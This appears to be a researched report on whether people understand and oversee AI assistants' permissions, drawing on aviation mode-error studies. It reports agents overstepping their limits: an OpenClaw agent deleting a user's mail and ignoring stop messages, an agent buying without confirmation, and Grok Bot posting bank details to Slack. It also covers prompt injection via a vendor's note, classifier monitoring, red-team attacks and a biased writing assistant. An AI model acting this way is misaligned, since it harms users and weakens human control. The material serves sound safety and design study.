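An assistant may also gain access to more accounts without the user clearly deciding to allow it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells an assistant called Grok Bot, and a customer can run several bots at once. According to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, the bots can exchange context, and a bot that signs into a company's systems may inherit access to the company's email and customer records. A user might connect one bot to a single service without realising how much access comes with the login, or that other bots can use what it finds.

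An assistant's requests for approval can change when a permission expires, when the user turns them off for one type of action, or when a company makes automatic review the default. The assistant can also act without asking when the user expects it to ask. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on agents that leak data and buy things without permission, describes a woman who wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. She thought the agent was only searching, but it skipped the usual confirmation step, ordered a swimsuit and paid with her refund.

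Instructions are the hardest part to keep track of because they may not appear on any settings page. eWeek reports that a Grok Bot can learn and save a routine by watching the user do it, then apply the user's corrections the next time. A correction meant for one unusual week could therefore become a standing rule. Instructions can also disappear, as a researcher at Meta discovered in February 2026.

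### The order to ask first

Summer Yue directed work at Meta on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger had released a few months earlier. It runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. Yue asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved.

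This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. In Yue's case, the summary left out the order to wait. The agent began deleting her mail because, as FAUN.dev's *a meta ai agent posted without permission then things got worse* explains, its only remaining goal was to clean the inbox.

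Yue saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. She wrote afterwards that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". She could stop the program directly from that computer.

What happened to Yue is closer to Degani's cruise control example than to a beginner's error, though she called it a rookie mistake and could have protected herself better by keeping the agent's access read-only. A chat can look the same before and after compaction, with the order to wait still on the screen, even though the model may no longer receive that order. Unless the software announces that it has shortened the conversation and shows which instructions survived, even an expert can't tell from rereading the chat whether this has happened.

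The stop messages failed for a related reason. A message telling the model to stop works only if the software delivers it in time and the model complies, whereas shutting down the program doesn't require the model's cooperation. Typing "stop" on a phone can feel like pressing a stop button, and Yue learned the difference while her mail was disappearing. She had noticed the error quickly but couldn't stop the assistant with her messages.

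OpenClaw users could also be wrong about who was able to control their agent. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many had left the agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, warned that outsiders could use a badly configured page to read every password and key the agent used. Someone with those could impersonate the user, who might see nothing unusual in the chat.

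### Bank details in the office chat

In the second case, each permission may have looked reasonable by itself. Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had a Grok Bot that handled his personal finances. In early October 2026, it posted what it called a monthly financial audit to his company's chat service, Slack. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the post gave his bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending on a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains. It appeared under Mac's name in a channel for the company's executives.

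When Mac confronted the bot, it said it was at fault and offered to check the channel and delete the post if it was still there. Deleting the post could limit the damage, but it wouldn't help with colleagues who had already read it.

Reports differ on the cause of the leak. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes it to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA blames a mix-up between the names of chats. Both could be right. A shared computer might explain how a bot with bank data could reach the company's Slack, and similar names might explain why it used that channel.

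The product was also changing quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) reported on 30 September that customers could now share bots with colleagues and connect bank accounts through Plaid, a service that links apps to banks. Each feature is easy to understand, but together they put private finances and office conversations in the same assistant.

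An ordinary list of permissions would probably not have warned Mac clearly, though perhaps he should have read the fine print, as Ancell's article suggests. He could have known that his bots could read his bank account and post to Slack, but not realised that they could post information from his bank account to Slack. If an assistant can read and write in six connected accounts, the list has six entries, but there are 6 × 5, or 30, routes for information to move from one account to another. A seventh account adds one entry and 12 routes.

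Yue's and Mac's stories became news because they were startling, so we can't use them to judge how often such things happen. Both people also work in technology and were trying out new products on their own accounts, which makes them more adventurous than most users but also better able to understand what they had switched on.

### What ordinary users understand

Shome, Krishnan and Das's *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* has some evidence on less specialised users. Before watching people try Operator and Manus, the researchers reviewed how companies marketed 102 agents. They sorted the advertised uses into three groups: carrying out tasks across services, creating things such as documents, and finding or analysing information. The same product might do all three, so a buyer can learn little from the label "agent" about whether the product will write a report or make a booking.

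The two agents that people then tried were poor at recognising their own limits, so users couldn't rely on them to correct a wrong expectation. The agents also acted as if users already trusted them, before giving them much reason to. The cockpit findings were similar: pilots' incomplete knowledge and the displays' poor feedback made each other worse. A pilot who gets no clear sign of what the automation is doing can't learn from experience that they have misunderstood it.

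But Shome and colleagues did not test whether people could say what an assistant was still allowed to do two weeks after connecting it to their mail. Such users would probably do worse, since they would have to remember old decisions and the software might have changed. This is a guess, and it could be wrong for people who chose a few simple permissions and never changed them.

### Would one control panel solve it?

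Companies could provide a single page that shows whether the assistant is on, what it can read and change in each account, which actions need approval, and every standing instruction. Anyone unsure which mode the assistant is in could check there, which wasn't possible with Degani's remote control.

Such a panel would help most if its rules were binding. If Yue had been able to set "never delete without asking" in a panel, and software outside the model had enforced it, compaction could not have removed the rule. The agent might still have tried to delete her mail, but the software would have blocked it. Enforcement is a better argument for a panel than the convenience of seeing all the settings together.

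To help Mac, a panel would have needed rules about where information may go, such as "nothing from my bank goes to Slack", as well as a list of his accounts. Either Mac would have had to think of that rule beforehand, or the company could have made it the default. A default is more realistic, because few people will go through 30 routes and decide on each one.

It is also unclear who would run the panel. The phone's maker, the email provider, the employer and the assistant's developer each control some of the settings and may not be able to see the rest. One company's page might show that the assistant can't send email while another program on the same phone still lets it do so. An incomplete panel could be worse than none if people thought it was complete.

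Sarter and Woods would instead start by reducing the number and complexity of modes. An assistant could offer three settings: suggest only, act but ask before anything leaves the mailbox, or act freely. Companies might object that different customers want different things, and Sarter and Woods acknowledge this pressure on designers. But they also found that pilots became skilled with only some of the modes and relied on those. If professionals do this, email users probably won't miss most of the 19,683 combinations.

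Even a complete panel describes only the present state. An email user also needs to know what the assistant will do when a supplier writes at three in the morning, just as Degani's driver needed to know what the car would do when he lifted his foot. A preview could help by letting the user choose an old message and see which actions the software's rules would allow, block or hold for approval if a similar one arrived tonight. The software should base the preview on the rules it enforces, because the model's own description of what it would do could be wrong.

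Researchers could test all this with people's own accounts. One group would keep today's scattered settings, another would get a single panel, and a third would get the panel and the preview. Over a month, some permissions would expire, some long conversations would be compacted, and the researchers would change a few defaults. Participants would give general consent to these changes but wouldn't be told when they happened. Every few days, each person would answer two questions on their phone: "Can the assistant send mail from your work account right now without asking?" and "If this message arrived tonight, would the assistant ignore it, ask you or act?"

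The researchers would then run the message through a copy of the account and compare the result with the prediction. The two questions would show whether people knew which mode the assistant was in and whether they could predict what it would do. Someone guessing would get the first right half the time and the second a third of the time, so people using the panel would have to do better than that and better than people using today's settings.

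Answers would be most informative just after a change that the participant hadn't made. If the panel group did well then without being told to look, the single page would have solved much of the problem. If they did well only after opening it, companies would also need to notify people of changes.

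## Do visible signs of activity get noticed?

A notice helps only if people see it and understand what it means. Airliners have long displayed mode changes directly in front of the pilots, and airlines train pilots to check them. Researchers have tracked pilots' eye movements to find out how often they check.

### Where pilots look

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour. The main flight display shows the names of the active modes near the speed and altitude. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a later review for the US aviation regulator, reports that the pilots looked at these names only 2.5% of the time, or about a minute and a half. Their glances at the names lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds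 for the other instruments on the same display.

When a mode changes, a green box appears around the new name for ten seconds, but pilots often didn't look. According to a NASA report on the same experiment, pilots had still not looked after 20 seconds for 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of automatic changes they probably expected, and 40% of automatic changes they had less reason to expect. Pilots looked least often at the changes most likely to surprise them, though the differences are small.

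Björklund and colleagues found much the same in 2006, when six two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London. They had usable eye-tracking data for 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at 47% of the new modes within ten seconds and another 13% in the next ten. They hadn't checked the other 40% by then. Pilots who were monitoring checked slightly more of the new modes than those who were flying (65% against 56%).

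Crews were supposed to check each new mode by eye and then say it aloud. The 12 flights had 521 mode changes, including those without eye-tracking data, and pilots called out only 146. In 114 of those 146 cases, they spoke before looking. The check is meant to catch the times when a pilot presses a button and the automation enters a different mode from the one the pilot expects, and a pilot who speaks from memory will miss those.

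Pilots watch the mode display more closely at some times than at others. In a 2015 study of landing approaches that Sarter also reviews, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the display for about 12% of the flight, and the monitoring pilot glanced at it every 4.1 seconds on average. However, an approach is a short period when the mode matters a great deal, and one of the pilots has the job of monitoring. Someone with an AI assistant in their email has no comparable short period to focus on and no one assigned to monitor the assistant.

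### Looking without noticing

Three times during each flight in the 747 study, the experimenters changed the displayed mode to one that was wrong for that part of the flight and left it there for several minutes. The eye tracker recorded 31 cases in which a pilot looked at the wrong mode, but the pilot pointed out the mistake in only one.

These false displays didn't change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who checked the speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. Pilots prefer to check what the aircraft is doing, and this is often sensible. An email user who looks at the budget instead of the assistant's settings page does something similar.

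The habit fails when two modes look the same until it is too late, as with the cruise control that sped a driver into an intersection. In another part of the study, the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, which switched the automation to a mode called VNAV ALT. In this mode the aircraft cruised normally but would not begin its descent automatically. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before the descent was due. At least nine of the others had looked at the name VNAV ALT and done nothing. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, reports that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

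More prominent lettering wouldn't have helped those nine, since they had already looked at it. They needed to know what the mode would do, which they might have learned from a message such as "will not descend automatically". Similarly, users could see an assistant's icon or a label such as "auto-organise on" and still not know that the assistant will archive a supplier's correction overnight.

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why people can look at something without taking it in. Their minds may be elsewhere, or they may be concentrating on something else in the same place. In one experiment, almost half of the people following the action in a video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Even a loud warning can fail. In several crashes, disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an alarm repeated "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

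They conclude that eye movements alone are a poor measure of awareness, and that the best evidence is whether the pilot takes the right action. Software companies should be equally careful with their figures. The number of users who opened a notification, like the number of pilots who looked at a mode indicator, doesn't show how many people corrected a mistake.

### Sounds and pedals

If people don't look at a visible signal, a designer can use sound instead. In a 1986 study by Andrew Monk, a computer made a sound with each keystroke, and the sound depended on the mode. This reduced mode errors by a third. Monk argued that sound works well for this purpose because people don't constantly watch the screen while they work.

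Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, point out that Monk's sounds are limited because they are "reactive", meaning the user hears one only after pressing a key. That is soon enough to correct a wrong letter, but a sound that plays as an email is sent comes too late to stop it. A "proactive" cue is present before the user acts.

Sellen and colleagues compared two proactive cues in a simplified version of vi, a text editor notorious for mode errors. The same keys moved the cursor in one mode and typed letters in the other. Twelve experts and twelve beginners had to insert a word after each of about 75 capitalised words in a document. Another computer beeped every few seconds, and they had to turn to it and click on a number, which made it easy to forget which mode the editor was in.

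Participants switched to typing mode either with the keyboard or by holding down a foot pedal, which they released to go back to moving the cursor. In half of the sessions, the whole screen also turned dark pink in typing mode. Both the pedal and the colour reduced errors, but the pedal explained about three times as much of the variation in errors. The pedal, unlike the colour, also helped people resume editing faster after an interruption, which suggests that they spent less time working out which mode they were in.

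The experts made slightly more errors than the beginners on average, though the difference could have been chance. Many experts had picked up the habit of pressing the escape key an extra time to be sure which mode they were in, because the ordinary editor didn't show it.

People can look away from a coloured screen more easily than they can stop feeling their own foot on a held pedal. The colour also competes for their visual attention with the text they are editing. And because they must hold the pedal down to keep the mode on, doing so continuously reminds them that they chose it.

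Sellen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 15 experts, to test whether using the foot was enough to reduce errors. They added a pedal that users pressed once to enter typing mode and again to leave it. On the stricter count, which leaves out extra presses of the escape key, this pedal was no better than the keyboard. The pedal that users held down again produced the fewest errors, and 11 of the 15 participants liked it best. So its advantage came mostly from users having to keep holding it to stay in typing mode.

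Most settings on an AI assistant work like the pedal that people press once. A user who lets the assistant send email on Monday gets no physical reminder on Thursday that it still can. For a short task, such as filling in an order, a company could copy the held pedal by having the user keep a finger on the screen and stopping the assistant as soon as they let go. Nobody could keep a finger there for a job that takes all night. A permission that expires after a day limits how long someone can forget about it, but gives no reminder before then.

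Sellen and colleagues tested two modes with people sitting at a desk, in sessions of about an hour and a half at most. They acknowledge that people might get used to the feel of a pedal over a longer period. Their results are good evidence for cues that users maintain themselves, but they don't show that a buzzing phone would work as well. A buzz is also felt, but the phone keeps it going without any action by the user.

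### Lights on laptops and phones

The small light beside a laptop's webcam is simpler than a mode display, because it only has to show that the camera is on. In *Somebody's Watching Me* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice it. On average, 45% of participants working on the computer noticed the light, compared with only 5% of those who sat in front of the computer but worked on paper.

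In a follow-up experiment, symbols also appeared on the screen itself, where people working on the computer were already looking. The share who noticed rose sharply, to 93% during computer work and 59% during work on paper. Those working on paper also had the computer right in front of them.

A prominent position seems to help people notice that something has started, but it may do much less to help them notice that something has gone wrong. In the flight simulator study, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved an automated gauge to the centre of the screen and found no improvement in monitoring. This seems to conflict with the result for new symbols, but the two studies measured different things. People can notice a new symbol as soon as it appears, whereas the gauge was always there and they had to keep judging whether its reading was normal.

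Phones similarly show a small coloured dot or icon at the top of the screen when an app is using the camera or microphone. We can't infer from the laptop figures how many people notice it, because people hold phones closer and use them differently. But like the laptop light, it works only if people look at it, and they can't see it when the phone is in a pocket.

A camera light is also useful because the camera is usually off, so a light that comes on outside a video call is suspicious. An assistant that reads mail all day would keep its light on all day. Even if the light came on only when the assistant changed something, an assistant that made 300 changes a day and one mistake in a five-day week would turn it on 1,500 times for every mistake, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

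Do, Park and colleagues built a webcam cover that depends much less on the user noticing the camera's light. A film over the lens stays opaque while the camera is off. When the light comes on, the user has to press a button to clear the film. Someone who misses the light therefore stays hidden, whereas an ordinary webcam can record them without their knowledge.

That is a good principle for anything an assistant could do without the user noticing. If a user misses a notice that the assistant has saved a message to the team as a draft, the message will be late, but if the notice was that the assistant had sent it, the user may have misinformed the whole team.

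### Watching an agent on deceptive pages

Watching an agent work on screen gives a person much more information than a light does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of watching works on web pages that try to manipulate people. They built 16 pages, each with one "dark pattern", a design trick such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or a false claim that an offer is about to end.

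Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's agent, on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what they saw. Letting it play counted as approval.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people avoided the trick more often with the agent in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it both with and without the agent. However, Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 tasks.

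Even the ten improvements don't all show that supervision works. The study compares people working alone with people watching an agent, so some of the gain may come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided the trick in six of those ten tasks with no human help. The effect of the human supervisor is easier to see in the five tasks where Operator, working alone, had stopped to ask the user what to do:

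| Trick on the page | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when watching Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to communicate or disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |

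Supervised use did better on four of these and worse on one. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so two or three people could account for some of the differences. But the first two gains are large, and they involve the kind of small print that people working alone tend to click through without reading.

Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't recognised it. Stopping is a reasonable response to a suspicious page, but the user then has to do the task themselves or go without the product, which makes the agent less useful.

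Participants also noticed less of the page when they supervised Operator. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator chose, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones."

The layout of the screen made this worse. One panel showed Operator's plan in words, and another showed what it was doing on the page. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues suggest marking the relevant part of the page itself, so that people don't have to look back and forth. They didn't test this idea, but the webcam results give it some support.

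Participants knew they were supposed to supervise, and each task was short. Someone who leaves an agent running in another window while they answer email would probably notice much less. But the money and personal details in the study were fictional, and people may watch more carefully when an agent is spending their own money.

### Labels on summaries and suggestions

When an assistant writes something, the cue may be a label on the text, but Apple's notification summaries show that a label can have little effect. In December 2024, an iPhone summary of BBC news alerts said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. In January 2025, another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place.

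Apple had already marked summaries with a small icon. After the complaints, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicised the rest to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. When it brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, it let users choose whether to have them and warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning.

Readers who know what the italics mean can tell that software wrote a summary, but not whether it is accurate, because accurate and inaccurate summaries look the same. To find an error, they have to open the original notifications, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. Letting people turn the feature off protects them better, because it doesn't depend on their noticing a typeface when they read the news.

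Labels work even less well when the assistant influences the user gradually. In an experiment that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Most didn't realise that the assistant was influencing them.

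These people could see and reject every suggestion, but they missed the pattern across suggestions, each of which may have seemed reasonable. An assistant that drafts email could have a similar effect if it consistently made a user's replies a little more agreeable or recommended one supplier slightly more warmly than another, and no single draft would look like an error.

In later experiments on other political and social questions, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither measure prevented the shift in attitudes. Like the pilots who read the mode's name and did nothing, the participants had the information, but it didn't show them which sentence to change or how far their own opinion had moved.

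These experiments used a deliberately biased assistant and measured opinions soon after a single writing task, so they don't show that ordinary email suggestions are biased or that the effect lasts. They still give companies a reason to test suggestions for bias themselves, because users probably won't detect it.

### What a cue for an inbox would need

The wording and timing of a cue could affect whether the user catches the misfiled invoice. An icon could light up while the assistant tidies the inbox, or a line could appear beside the total in the budget: "The supplier sent a second invoice for $4,300. This total uses the first, for $4,800." The user sees the line while working on the budget, and it gives them the two facts they need to correct the mistake.

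The evidence supports putting the cue where the user is already looking, as the webcam study did, and showing it before the action takes effect. It also favours cues that the user has to maintain, at least for short tasks. The evidence for describing the consequence instead of naming the mode is less direct, because it comes from pilots who read a name and didn't act on it, and the study didn't test a better message.

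The assistant can write that line only if some part of the software has detected the second invoice. A fixed rule that compares amounts might detect it, but users would see no line for mistakes that no rule covers.

In most of these experiments, the user was also at a screen or in a cockpit, and the cue was available when it mattered. Even the participants in the webcam study who worked on paper sat in front of a lit computer. If an assistant works while the phone is put away with its screen off, the user can't see a cue on that screen.

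Sound and vibration can reach someone who isn't looking, though a sound would either wake a sleeping user or go unheard. In both experiments, the feedback came from the user's own actions: Monk's sounds followed the user's keystrokes, and the user worked the pedal by foot. Neither experiment shows whether people would understand a buzz about something an assistant had done unprompted, or how many days of buzzes about harmless actions it would take before they stopped checking.

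The assistant could hold its notice until morning, but by then the action would be finished, and the user would have to pick the notice out from everything else that arrived overnight. A webcam cover works even when the user isn't paying attention, and the assistant could handle actions that the user can't reverse in a similar way. It would prepare the message to the team but leave it unsent, so that nothing happens if the user sleeps through the notice.

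## Do confirmations stop harmful actions, and does automatic review do better?

If the assistant leaves its message to the team unsent overnight, either the user or an automatic reviewer has to decide whether to send it. Anthropic compared human and automatic review of coding commands, and the people did far worse. How far that result applies to email depends on what a confirmation shows and on whether the user or the reviewer knows the fact that makes an action wrong.

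### Warnings that people obey

The largest body of evidence on real decisions comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to track how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, and Chrome users past a quarter. When the browser couldn't verify a site's secure connection, Firefox users continued a third of the time and Chrome users 70% of the time. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, but such a wide gap suggests that warning design matters.

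Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, but they also advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. An assistant that asks before every action does the opposite. Browser warnings are fairly rare and people can often do without the page, whereas an assistant's question holds up work the user asked for, and the answer is nearly always yes. If one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.8% of the time.

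Phone permissions are a closer comparison. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it, and a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to the list or understood it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites this study alongside evidence that people accept a consent request out of habit when it resembles ones they have seen before. An assistant's confirmations all look much alike, so people may accept them out of habit too.

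### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published its comparison in August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

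Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier, which judges commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
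| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the tester's judgement to the classifier's would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which weakens the case for keeping the user as a backup to catch what the classifier misses.

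Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change over the session. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later figure may include a larger share of careless testers.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose plainly dangerous commands of the kind its classifier's rules describe. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people would probably look harder at a command that could wipe their own files. But even if they caught three times the share that the testers did, that would be about 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught.

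The experiment's results also don't include a figure for harmless commands that either side refused, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had reported in March that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, so auto mode's score doesn't seem to come from blocking everything.

### What people do on their own computers

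Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably safe. Their settings are better evidence. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command starting with a word such as "python", which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

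*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). People report things that went wrong, so these numbers don't show how often approval works.

An office worker is unlikely to write a rule about Python, but "don't ask again" is tempting in any program, and the worker may know even less about what clicking it allows.

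### Approving a plan instead of each step

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual commands. This seems to favour plans, though people reject them for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) lists plan approval among the ways to interrupt people less, since one decision can replace a question at every step. A plan is also easier to read than a command.

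*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice a bad plan. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older model, for six simulated tasks such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could check and correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither.

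The agent's plan was flawed in three of the tasks, and most people trusted it anyway. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 3% to 21% recognised a flawed one, depending on the task and group. The lowest figure was for booking a television repair.

Editing the plan helped in one case where it was flawed and did harm elsewhere. A plan for two currency exchanges put both in a single step, so the agent made only one. Nobody succeeded at this task without editing, and 10% to 13% succeeded with it. For setting an alarm, where the original plan was correct, editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to about 78%. Agents now write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users will more often see plans that are already correct and that editing could make worse.

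Checking each action clearly helped in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from about 5% to about 23% when people could correct its choices.

The misfiled invoice resembles the trip to Japan. "Archive duplicates, update the budget, tell the team" is a good plan, but the assistant later mistakes the supplier's correction for a duplicate. A user could review the plan carefully before approving it and still end up with the wrong total. Plan approval is better suited to catching mistakes in the plan itself, such as a step to message the team when the user wanted to tell only their manager.

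### Confirmations for everyday tasks

On certain sensitive sites, such as email, OpenAI's 2025 agent in ChatGPT required users to watch it work as well as answer its confirmations. This guards against users starting a task and walking away. But they can still miss errors while watching, as the pilots who looked straight at a wrong mode did, and having to watch removes much of the reason for delegating. The requirement also makes no sense for Dots, which work while the user is away and rely instead on approvals, the user's own rules and a separate check.

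*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing these arrangements with ordinary users. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

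In one group, every action needed the user's approval. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| | Asked about everything | Model referred some | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
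| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions carried out, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Designers of automatic review should worry about the results in the middle column. The model identified every unrequested action but left the decision to the users, who let nearly half of those actions through. Auto mode usually blocks actions it classifies as harmful, but a reviewer that only refers actions to the user can't be much safer than the user's decisions.

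People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. It isn't clear why they then approved more. People who chose "never" for a category weren't asked about it, so those who were asked may have been more permissive. All three groups felt about equally in control.

However, Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and users welcomed some of these actions. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages, so they were evidently telling the two apart. Participants had no real money or messages at risk and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

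### A better question

More time and better information do seem to help. Hossain and colleagues tested a case much like the supplier's invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file named "report.csv". The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request gives the user a reason to refuse.

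Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about requests in email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
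| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

In the invoice case, the last prompt told the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The statement itself may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could be anything from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

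At 33 seconds each, answering 15 questions a day takes about eight minutes, but answering 150 takes 83. The volunteers also had an easier job than someone supervising their own inbox. They made only 12 decisions, too few to cause much fatigue, and half involved something unsafe. Someone who sees one bad request in several hundred would probably read less carefully.

A prompt like the last one also needs software that tracks where a file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' version detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test without users. When they let it block actions by itself, harmful outcomes fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. This weakens the case for asking users at all. If the software has identified raw rows in the file, and the user has said "totals only", it can block the file from being sent without prompting anyone.

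### Automatic review in real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

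Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 sessions in each caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of these. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

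Outside companies tested auto mode too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen set is more convincing because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit those attacks.

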